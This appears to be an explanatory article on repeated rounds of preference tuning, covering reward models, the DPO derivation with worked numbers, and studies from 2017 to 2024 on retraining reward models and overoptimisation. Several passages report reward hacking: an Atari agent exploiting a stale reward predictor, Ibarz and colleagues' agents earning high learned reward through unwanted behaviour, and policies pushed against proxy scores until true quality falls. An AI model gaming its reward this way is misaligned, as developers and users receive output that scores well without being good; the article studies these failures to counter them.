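# Repeated rounds of preference tuning: retrained reward models and the techniques that keep training stable

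## Reward models, preference pairs and direct preference optimization

Preference tuning trains a chat model using comparisons between replies. A person, or sometimes another language model, reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the developer then adjusts the chat model to favour replies like the one picked. This stage follows pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons serve as a proxy for what people want from a reply because nobody can write down a formula for it.

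Developers often run the stage several times. They collect comparisons of the latest model's answers, retrain, collect comparisons of the new model's answers, and retrain again. Each pass is a round. Meta's recipe for its Llama 3 models, set out in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), has four training steps per round:

1. Train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, on the human comparisons.
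2. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current chat model and keep the one with the highest score (rejection sampling).
3. Train the chat model to reproduce the answers kept, along with other data (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT).
4. Train the result on pairs of answers with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed.

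Researchers call the chat model being trained the "policy", meaning a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, which is widely available training software, gives a short example in which the prompt is "What color is the sky?", the chosen answer is "It is blue." and the rejected answer is "It is green."

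### The probability of an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. "It is blue." might split into "It", "is", "blue" and the full stop. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given all the tokens before that position.

Plain text doesn't mark who is speaking or when a reply ends, so developers add special tokens in a layout called a chat template. Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation describes a template in which a pair of header tokens encloses the role of each message's author (system, user, assistant, or a fourth role for tool output). An end-of-turn token closes the reply. A separate end-of-message token marks where the model pauses for a tool call, so a single turn can hold several messages, each with its own header.

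According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, a prompt in this format always ends with the user's last message followed by the assistant header. In the sky example, the header is therefore part of the prompt, and the answer has five tokens, four of text and then the end-of-turn token. The reply runs on if the model gives the end-of-turn token too little probability, and breaks off if the model gives it too much too early.

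The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the policy gives "It" a probability of 0.5, "is" 0.9, "blue" 0.6, the full stop 0.9 and the end-of-turn token 0.95. (These numbers, like all the probabilities and scores for the sky example, are invented.) The product is 0.23. For an answer of several hundred tokens such a product becomes too small for a computer to store comfortably, so practitioners take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. With x for the prompt, y for the answer, yₜ for its token at position t, and π for the policy:

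log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

For "It is blue." the sum is −0.69 − 0.11 − 0.51 − 0.11 − 0.05 = −1.47. If "green" has a probability of 0.02 where "blue" has 0.6, and everything else is equal, the sum for "It is green." is −4.87. Log-probabilities are never positive, and a sum closer to zero means a more likely answer.

### Supervised fine-tuning and the reward model

SFT takes one answer per prompt and raises its likelihood. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative log-likelihood of that answer:

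SFT loss = −log π(y | x)

The loss for "It is blue." is 1.47. It is calculated only on the answer tokens; the Llama 3 developers masked the prompt, as is usual. The loss doesn't include "It is green." That answer becomes less likely only indirectly, because the probabilities at each position must add up to one.

The reward model does use the comparison. Rafailov and colleagues describe the common construction: take the fine-tuned language model and add one linear layer on top, which outputs a single number r(x, y). The difficulty is that annotators supply choices and no scores. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, bridges the gap by assuming that each answer has a hidden score and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference between their scores. With y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one:

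P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A score gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%. The reward model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the choice the annotator actually made:

reward-model loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

If the reward model scores the preferred response, "It is blue.", at 2 and "It is green." at 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the score of "It is blue." relative to that of "It is green."

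The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss as 2 and 1. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues show that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A single reward-model score therefore means very little on its own, and the loss does not guarantee that scores for different prompts are comparable. This does not affect rejection sampling, which only ranks answers to the same prompt. Bradley–Terry is also a fairly strong assumption about people's preferences, because one score per answer cannot represent a circular preference, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

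### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Given a reward model, the obvious next move is to train the policy towards high scores. Unrestricted, this goes badly, so the standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Write π₀ for the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy as it stood when this step began. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

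where the policy itself generates the answers y over which the average runs. The KL divergence is the average, over those same answers, of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x). It is zero when the two models agree completely and grows as they part. The constant β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, where the policy might otherwise collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

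Developers can pursue this objective with reinforcement learning, sampling answers and scoring them throughout training. DPO turns the same objective into a loss on preference pairs, so training doesn't require sampling or scoring new answers.

Put the penalty inside the average, so that the policy maximises the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). Change the sign and divide by β. The task is now to minimise the average of

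log [ π(y | x) / (π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ]

The denominator is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. It would be a proper probability distribution if it summed to one over all answers, so divide it by whatever it does sum to, a number Z(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the policy. Apart from the constant log Z(x), the expression is then a KL divergence between the policy and this rescaled reference model. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are identical. Hence

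best π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

A small β lets the best policy move very far from the reference model. In the sky example, the reference model's odds of "blue" over "green" are 30 to 1. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 1, the best policy multiplies those odds by about 2.7, giving 82 to 1. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by exp(10), roughly 22,000, giving about 660,000 to 1.

Nobody can compute Z(x), since it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation also works in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

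r(x, y) = β log(best π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The Z(x) terms cancel. What remains is the margin, m, and a loss of the same form as the reward model's:

m = β [ (log π(y⁺ | x) − log π₀(y⁺ | x)) − (log π(y⁻ | x) − log π₀(y⁻ | x)) ]

DPO loss = −log σ(m)

Each inner bracket is the increase in an answer's log-probability since the step began. β times this increase replaces the reward model's score, so Rafailov and colleagues call it an implicit reward. This step doesn't use the separate reward model, which selects answers for SFT in the four-step round. DPO needs four log-probabilities per pair. Two come from the frozen reference model, so a developer can compute them once and store them. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training that this cuts peak memory by about half.

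The DPO derivation is exact if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policy fully reaches the optimum. Training on a finite set of pairs only approximates this result. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning applies the KL penalty to newly sampled answers throughout training, whereas in DPO the dataset and the chosen β determine in advance how far the policy will move.

### One update, worked through

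The direction of a DPO update comes from the gradient of the loss, which for one pair is

−β · σ(−m) · [ ∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x) ]

where ∇ stands for the direction in the model's parameters that raises the quantity after it fastest. Training steps against the gradient, so it pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down with equal weight. (The paper's appendix prints the argument of σ with the opposite sign; the version in its main text is the correct one.)

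The factor σ(−m) reduces the contribution of pairs that the policy already separates well. It is 0.5 when the margin is 0, 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.05 at a margin of 3. A pair in the wrong order gets a factor above 0.5. When Rafailov and colleagues raised the chosen answers' likelihood and lowered the rejected answers' likelihood without this factor, the model degenerated, and one of its summaries of a Reddit post consisted almost entirely of the word "when".

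Take β = 0.1, the default in their paper and also Meta's setting for Llama 3. At the first update the policy and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0, the loss is 0.693 and the weight on each of the two pushes is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. How far the two log-probabilities then move depends on the learning rate and on the network, since the same parameters produce both answers and a push on one also shifts the other. Here are two possible outcomes:

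| | Log-probability, "It is blue." | Log-probability, "It is green." | Margin | Loss | σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | −1.47 | −4.87 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Outcome A | −1.37 | −5.27 | 0.05 | 0.668 | 0.488 |
| Outcome B | −1.97 | −5.87 | 0.05 | 0.668 | 0.488 |

In outcome A, the chosen answer's log-probability rises by 0.10 and the rejected answer's falls by 0.40. The difference is 0.50, which multiplied by β gives a margin of 0.05. In outcome B, both fall, the chosen answer's by 0.50 and the rejected answer's by 1.00. The difference is again 0.50, so the DPO loss is the same, although the probability of "It is blue." has dropped from 23% to 14%. The SFT loss on that answer would have risen from 1.47 to 1.97. Because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, it can improve while the chosen answer's probability falls, which researchers call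 likelihood displacement.

Each log-probability is a sum over tokens, so one can also see which tokens affect the loss. "It" and "is" follow identical text in both answers, so their terms are equal and cancel. The first terms that can differ are those for "blue" and "green". The full stop and the end-of-turn token also occur in both answers, but they follow different words, so their terms need not cancel, and the loss raises the probability of the same token in one answer and lowers it in the other. Some developers leave formatting tokens out of the loss because of this conflict.

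Response length also matters because DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens. At β = 0.1, a margin of 1 requires the chosen answer's gain in log-probability to exceed the rejected answer's by 10. If both answers have five tokens, this takes a large average change of 1 per token, upwards in the chosen answer and downwards in the rejected one. At 284 tokens, the average response length in Meta's preference data for Llama 3, a change of less than 0.02 per token is enough. For this reason, Hugging Face offers a variant of the loss that divides by the number of tokens.

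### Whose answers, and how far to trust the score

Data is on-policy when its answers come from the model being trained, or from one very close to it. Answers from another model, a human writer or a much older version of the policy are off-policy. The DPO formula works with either kind, but Rafailov and colleagues' outline of the method samples both answers from the reference model. When they had to use a public dataset whose source model was unavailable, they first fine-tuned a model on the chosen answers and used it as the reference, to reduce the mismatch between the reference model and the data. In the sky example, if the policy would reply with a paragraph on the scattering of sunlight, training on a pair of three-word sentences adjusts answers it would rarely give. On-policy data also becomes off-policy as training continues, because every update moves the policy away from the model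 that wrote the data.

Overoptimisation occurs when the reward model's score rises while true quality, as people would judge it, falls. This happens because the score is an estimate fitted to a limited set of comparisons, and a policy trained to raise it will eventually produce answers on which the estimate is wrong. The KL penalty limits the damage but does not remove the cause. DPO has no separate reward score, but Lambert warns that a small β still leaves the policy free to overoptimise. Rafailov and colleagues saw performance decline slightly during one of their DPO runs and left open whether this was overoptimisation.

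## 2017 to 2023: why reward models were retrained on fresh data

A reward model stays fixed once its training ends, so it becomes less reliable as the policy's answers diverge from the ones annotators compared. Developers can respond by collecting comparisons of the newer answers and retraining the reward model. This is expensive, so it matters how much it helps and why. New comparisons might help because they add training data or because they come from the current policy. Much of the evidence from these years does not separate the two effects.

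### Early and continuing feedback in games and robots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) separated the two effects. They trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the game score or the robot's built-in reward. Instead, people watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network, the reward predictor, assigned a reward to each moment of a clip. The researchers trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss, using the sum of a clip's predicted rewards as the clip's score.

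While the agent adjusted its behaviour to raise the predicted reward, the system picked pairs of clips from that behaviour for annotators to compare, and the predictor trained on all the comparisons collected so far. The first clips showed an agent with random initial parameters. Labelling slowed as training went on, so that by the time the agent had taken twice as many steps, annotators were answering about half as many queries per unit of time. The researchers wanted a usable predictor from the start, but also labels for behaviour that appeared only later.

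The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which ones mattered. In one variant, all the comparisons came from the beginning of training. The number of comparisons stayed the same, at 700 for each robot task and about 5,500 for each Atari game, so the only differences were when the labels were collected and which behaviour they covered. A program replaced the annotators and always chose the clip with the higher true reward, so labelling mistakes can't explain the results. The researchers averaged results over five runs per robot task and three per game.

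The predictor trained only on early data did poorly. Christiano and colleagues explain that the situations an agent encounters change as it learns, so a predictor fitted to early behaviour captures only part of the true reward, and maximising that part can produce bizarre behaviour. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its volleys repeated the same sequence of events indefinitely.

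This small controlled test gives good reason to think that stale feedback can fail badly, but it is weaker evidence of how badly such feedback would fail for a chat model. Clips of an untrained agent show almost no competent play. A language model that has been through pre-training and SFT already gives sensible answers, so comparisons of its first answers cover far more of the behavior that matters.

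In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added expert demonstrations to the clip comparisons and beat an imitation-only baseline in seven of nine games. Even with this good starting point, they ran into reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high learned reward through behaviour nobody wanted.

### Online collection for language models

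Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, repeated the comparison with text. They started from the 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 and gave it four tasks. In two, it continued an excerpt from a book, either in a positive, happy tone or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarised Reddit posts or news articles. Annotators chose the best of four texts. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then trained the policy with a KL penalty using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes many small updates.

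In the offline version, every label concerned texts from the original language model. In the online version, labelling continued during training on samples from the current policy. If N₀ is the number of labels available at the start, N the total number and f the fraction of training completed, the run paused whenever it had fewer labels than

N₀ + (N − N₀)(1 − (1 − f)²)

The researchers had to collect three quarters of the additional labels by halfway through training. They trained the reward model before the first PPO step and retrained it 19 times afterwards. Each time, they started from the original language model with a new final layer and made one pass through every label collected so far.

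They then generated texts from both versions for 1,024 excerpts or articles per task and let a majority of three annotators decide:

| Task | Labels per version | Online preferred | Offline preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Vivid description | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

(In their introduction, Ziegler and colleagues give 71% for the Reddit summaries. The table follows their detailed results.)

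Fresh data therefore made almost no difference on the style tasks. Ziegler and colleagues suggest this may be because such tasks need very little data, as a language model can learn to classify sentiment from a handful of labels. With offline data, 5,000 labels did about as well as 20,000 on these tasks.

The online version won on summarisation with the same number of labels as the offline version, so the amount of data cannot explain the gap. Chance might explain part of it. With 1,024 articles, the sampling error is only about 1.5 percentage points, but each row compares just two training runs, and runs vary. On the Reddit task, the online model with 60,000 labels lost to an online model with 30,000 labels, 40% to 60%. Extra labels are unlikely to do that much harm, so most of this gap is presumably variation between runs, and it isn't much smaller than the online version's advantage over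 the offline one. The online version also led by about three points on the news articles in ROUGE, an automatic score for the word overlap between a summary and a human-written one, but the researchers note that this gap may be largely noise. On the Reddit posts, the two versions' ROUGE scores were nearly equal.

Annotators may also have been rewarding copying itself. The online model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Annotators preferred its summaries to the human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. Copying does keep a summary accurate, and when the researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset themselves, 26 of the model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. But they also suspected that annotators who wanted to work quickly were mainly checking for copied text. Fresh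 comparisons can correct a reward model that mispredicts annotators' choices, but they can't correct flaws in how annotators choose.

Careless labelling was harder to catch in time in the online setting, because some of an annotator's labels might already have gone into the reward model before the labelling company identified the problem. The software was also awkward because labelling, reward-model training and reinforcement learning depended on each other, so a bug in any of them broke the whole run.

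For these reasons, Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting data in batches. Developers would collect comparisons of the original model's outputs, train a reward model, and freeze it while they trained the policy. Then they would collect comparisons of the new policy's outputs and repeat the process, retraining the reward model from scratch on all the data collected so far. Modern rounds follow nearly the same procedure. Ziegler and colleagues based their recommendation partly on practical considerations and partly on a 2016 dialogue study by Li and colleagues, which found in simulation that online and batched training performed similarly.

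### Batches in practice

Several of the same researchers carried out the plan at OpenAI the following year. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They sent large batches of comparisons to annotators, retrained on all the labels collected so far, and kept in much closer touch with the annotators than before. They trained four generations of reward models during the project.

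According to their published label counts, the first generation trained on about 10,800 comparisons, the second on 41,900, the third on 47,100 and the last on 64,700. Each generation kept the earlier comparisons. The first two generations' data contained no summaries from a policy trained with reinforcement learning, and in the last, slightly less than a quarter of the comparisons included at least one. Even after several rounds, most of the reward model's training data therefore concerned older or simpler models. The final policies started from a supervised model rather than an earlier reinforcement-learning policy, so mainly data carried over from one generation to the next.

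Keeping old labels assumes that annotators' standards stay the same. To check this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. Annotators preferred the human-written summaries at a roughly constant rate, which gave no sign that their standards had shifted.

Annotators preferred the final 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The paper describes how Stiennon and colleagues ran repeated rounds, but it provides little evidence about the value of fresh data itself. They had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from and chose what seemed best at the time, and later reward models also benefited from better training settings and cleaner data.

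They did run a controlled test of a reward model that stays fixed. They trained a series of policies against a third-generation reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties, so that each policy moved further from the supervised model. Annotators then compared the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, annotators preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became anti-correlated with human preferences. The researchers did not test refreshing the reward model midway, so the experiment doesn't show how much that would have helped.

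Another of their measurements looks like direct evidence of staleness, but it is ambiguous:

| Source of both summaries | Larger reward model agrees with an annotator | Two annotators agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| 6.7B supervised model | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| 6.7B policy after reinforcement learning | 62.3% | 60.4% |

The reward model agrees with people less often on the trained policy's summaries, but people also agree with each other less often on them. A policy trained on preferences probably produces summaries of more even quality, which makes them harder to rank. The reward model's agreement drops about as much as one would expect from harder comparisons alone, though the last figure for annotators has a standard error of almost six points.

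### A gold model in place of people

Finding where true quality starts to fall requires people's judgments at many points along many training runs, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by replacing the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. Its scores defined true quality, and it labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and recorded the gold score along the way. The proxy plays the role of an ordinary reward model, and the gold score represents the true quality that a developer never gets to see.

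They optimised in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Best-of-n is the selection step of rejection sampling, applied to n answers with the proxy's scores. Its KL divergence from the original policy has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Gao and colleagues measured distance from the original policy as d = √KL. With the average gold score of the original policy set to zero, two curves fitted the results:

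best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In both formulas, α controls the initial improvement and β the later decline. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000. They then tested it up to n = 60,000 and found that it predicted the gold scores well, which is stronger support than a good fit to the data they used to choose it.

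The peak of each curve lies where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), with a value of α²/(4β). Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 (invented values, chosen to give round numbers):

| Answers sampled, n | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |

Sampling 22,000 answers would leave the developer about where 6 answers did, at several thousand times the cost.

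For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold score is α − β log d − β. It is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β times d. If α = 0.45 and β = 0.15, which are again invented values, the gold score peaks at 1.11 when d = e² ≈ 7.4, a KL divergence of about 55. It falls to 0.93 at a KL divergence of 144 and to zero at about 400. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, roughly in proportion to d, so the developer can't tell from it that the gold score has peaked.

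KL distances for best-of-n and reinforcement learning aren't comparable. Best-of-n searches close to the original policy, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy the previous step produced, and the result is a much larger KL divergence for a similar gain.

Several of the other findings bear on what a developer can do about the peak. Larger reward models overoptimised less. A larger policy did not make matters worse, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning acted like stopping early: it held the policy back, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without it. (The researchers caution that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.)

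More comparisons helped too, but only above about 2,000; below that, the proxies did little better than chance. Four passes over the same labels did no better than one, but one pass over four times as many labels did substantially better. This controlled result concerns the amount of data, not whether the extra comparisons should come from the newest policy.

### What a new reward model can repair

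Gao and colleagues' explanation of why the gold score peaks is the best argument from this period for fresh data in particular. They distinguish two kinds of error in the proxy.

Suppose first that the proxy score is the true quality plus independent random noise. Picking the highest-scoring answers partly selects for noise that happens to be high. If the noise has a third of the variance of the true quality, and both are normally distributed, true quality rises on average by only three quarters as much as the proxy score. But it still rises whenever the proxy score does, so noise of this kind can't make true quality peak and then fall.

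The other error appears when the policy produces answers outside the range the proxy was trained on. Suppose that longer answers were always better in the training data. The proxy learns to reward length, and the policy learns to write longer and longer answers, well past the point where the extra length helps. Gao and colleagues expect such errors to account for most of the decline, and so for most of β.

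Annotators comparing the new policy's answers would see the overlong ones and mark them down. Retraining the reward model on these comparisons should therefore correct the second kind of error, but the first kind would recur in every new reward model of the same quality.

The researchers turned this into a formula. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k rounds of d/k each, training a new reward model every time, and suppose α and β are the same in every round. Each round then adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k rounds together give

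R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Over the same total distance d, k rounds give a gold score βd log k higher than a single round. In the reinforcement-learning example, with d = 7.4, one round gives a gold score of 1.11, two rounds give 1.88 and four give 2.64. The term with α does not change, as the argument about noise suggests.

Gao and colleagues did not test this derivation, which assumes that distances add up across rounds and that each new reward model is as good around the new policy as the first one was around the original. The second assumption seems optimistic, because annotators in Stiennon and colleagues' study found the trained policy's summaries much harder to rank. The formula also can't hold for large k, because if every round ran to its own peak, k rounds would give k times the gold score of one, without limit. Very short rounds fall near d = 0, where the fitted curve has infinite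 slope. Gao and colleagues expected the curve to break down below some minimum distance and left it to others to find out where. In 2025, researchers simulated repeated rounds.

The single-round pattern has held up better. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the experiment qualitatively with openly available models and data. They also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators, because the original experiment's perfectly consistent labels were less realistic. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement-learning curve to DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The curve fitted well, although a parabola in d fitted about equally well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling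 Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They proposed a new law with a theoretical derivation, and the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

Coste and colleagues mainly sought a remedy that needs no new labels. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, then scored each answer by either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n, overoptimisation disappeared, even at 12,500 samples. With PPO, it disappeared once they added a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, and the resulting policy was clearly worse.

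Retraining on fresh data is therefore not the only defence. However, all five models in the ensemble were trained on the same comparisons, so they may share mistakes that won't show up as differences between their scores.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge a further limitation of all the gold-model experiments. The gold model is a language model with a scoring layer, so proxies may imitate its scores more easily than they would imitate human judgments. And because its score is true quality by definition, the experiments leave out the errors of annotators who choose what merely looks good, as Ziegler and colleagues' annotators may have done.

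### Weekly updates at Anthropic

Anthropic was already running such a cycle before Gao and colleagues published their formula. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues describe updating their policies and preference models (their term for reward models) about once a week with fresh human feedback. They report that this improved their datasets and models efficiently. Gao and colleagues cite this work when recommending periodic retraining to limit overoptimisation.

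The weekly schedule describes what was done in practice. Each week brings both a newer policy and a larger dataset, so we can't tell which of the two caused the steady improvement.

Bai and colleagues also found that the reward in reinforcement learning rose roughly linearly with √KL, so doubling the gain in reward takes about four times the KL divergence. This reward is the preference model's own score, so a straight line doesn't establish that training is going well. Gao and colleagues' proxy scores followed a similar line while the gold score was falling.

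### Llama 2: five versions and a case of forgetting

Meta applied the practice to a widely used chat model with openly available weights. *Llama 2* (July 2023) describes five successive versions of the chat model, named RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5 after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compared pairs of model outputs for helpfulness and safety. As comparisons accumulated, Meta trained new reward models on them and used these to train the next version of the chat model.

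Meta used only rejection sampling and fine-tuning up to the fourth version, then added PPO on top of the rejection-sampled model. This order makes sense given Gao and colleagues' comparison. Rejection sampling picks the best of what the current model already produces. PPO repeatedly updates the model and samples again, so the model can move further from its starting point, but PPO also depends more heavily on the reward model being accurate at that distance.

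Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated samples for rejection sampling. The smaller chat models trained on its answers, so their fine-tuning data was off-policy in every round.

Meta reports that its reward models improved as it collected more preference data and that this allowed it to train progressively better chat models. This is again an account of practice, and the number of comparisons, the policy they came from, the reward model and, towards the end, the training algorithm all changed between versions. The improvement is good evidence that the whole procedure works, but it doesn't show how the models would have turned out if Meta had collected the same number of comparisons from the first version only. Christiano and colleagues and Ziegler and colleagues ran that test on a smaller scale.

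Developers have nevertheless treated the question as largely settled. Lambert identifies the two main challenges with preference data today as the cost and complexity of collecting it and the need for comparisons of the current model's own answers. Rejection sampling for Llama 3 likewise used answers from the latest chat model, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes as usually the best checkpoint from the previous round.

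The Llama 2 project also showed a drawback of relying on the newest data. At first, Meta fine-tuned each new version only on samples from the previous round. The model kept improving overall, but it got worse at some things that earlier versions had done well. Meta responded by adding the top-scoring samples from all earlier rounds.

Rejection sampling can cause this kind of forgetting because it keeps only answers that the current model produces. If one version becomes slightly worse at a task, its best samples for that task are also worse, and the next version trains on those, with no better answers to learn from. Samples from earlier versions help the model recover the ability because they include answers produced before it declined.

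A reward model needs comparisons of recent answers, since those are the answers it will have to score, although Ziegler and colleagues, Stiennon and colleagues and Meta all kept the older comparisons as well. Age matters much less in fine-tuning data, because an excellent answer from two rounds ago is still excellent. Meta reports that including older samples in fine-tuning worked during development, but it did not publish a comparison of otherwise identical models trained with and without them.

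## 2023 to 2024: direct preference optimization in repeated rounds

Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as a single run on a fixed set of preference pairs. The open chat model Zephyr popularised this approach in 2023, and many other open models followed. But a single run has the same weakness as a reward model that is never retrained, because its pairs contain answers from an earlier model. Rafailov and colleagues left open how a DPO policy behaves on answers unlike those.

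Training can move a policy far from its starting model. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites a measurement from Anthropic's reinforcement-learning runs, where the ratio of the trained policy's probability for an answer to the starting model's exceeded exp(25) on average, or about 72 billion. For an answer of 284 tokens, that is an average increase of only about 9% per token. Each word choice looks ordinary, but the starting model would almost never have written the whole answer, so a dataset collected beforehand is unlikely to contain anything close to it.

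Several groups therefore began, at about the same time, to repeat DPO on new answers. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) develops a theory of the procedure and tests it. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) traces the name "iterative DPO" to a 2023 paper by Xu and colleagues.

### One round, step by step

Dong and colleagues' version shows the usual steps:

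1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current policy. They used 20,000 prompts per round and gave the number of answers as 8 in one passage and 16 in another. They drew half at a temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7 (a lower temperature favours the likelier tokens).
2. Label the answers, in this case by scoring each one with a reward model.
3. Pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and drop the pair if the two are identical.
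4. Run DPO on the pairs from this round and all earlier ones.
5. Choose the starting point and the reference model for the next round, then return to step 1.

They ran three rounds, with β = 0.1 and two passes over the data in each.

Pairing the best answer with the worst gives a clearer contrast than pairing two at random. If the scores follow a normal distribution, two random answers differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, while the best and worst of eight differ by 2.85. The wider gap makes small scoring errors less likely to reverse the order. But as with best-of-n, selecting extreme scores also selects for errors in the scores.

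The choice of reference model determines how far the policy can go. Suppose that the reward r stays the same and that every round reaches its optimum. With the original model π₀ as a permanent reference, each round aims at the same policy, and only the data improves. If the previous round's policy becomes the reference instead, the reward factors multiply, and after k rounds the policy is proportional to

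π₀(y | x) · exp(k · r(x, y)/β)

which is the optimum for a penalty of β/k. In the sky example, with a reward gap of 1 and β = 1, the odds of "blue" over "green" start at 30 to 1 and go to 82, 222 and 603 to 1 over three rounds. With a permanent reference they would stay at 82. Real runs stop short of the optimum, but a moving reference still removes the pull back towards the original model. Xiong and colleagues kept the original as their reference and compared the moving kind to optimising the reward with no KL penalty.

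If the developer retrains the reward model between rounds, the exponent becomes (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ)/β. An early reward model's mistakes then stay in the policy until a later reward model outweighs them.

### Three sources of labels

Whether the reward signal is fresh depends on who or what labels the answers in step 2, which the name "iterative DPO" doesn't indicate.

Anthropic and Meta collected new human comparisons and retrained their reward models on them. They used these models for PPO and rejection sampling, but the same data would also work for DPO. Dong and colleagues consider new human comparisons ideal but too expensive for open-source developers.

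They instead used one reward model for all three rounds, trained once from Llama 3 8B Instruct on a mixture of public preference datasets. The policy generates new answers each round, but the same model scores them. If that model overrates long answers in round one, it still does so in round three, when the policy writes more of them. Gao and colleagues' argument that k rounds beat one assumed a new reward model every round, so it doesn't apply here, where all three rounds optimise against a single proxy.

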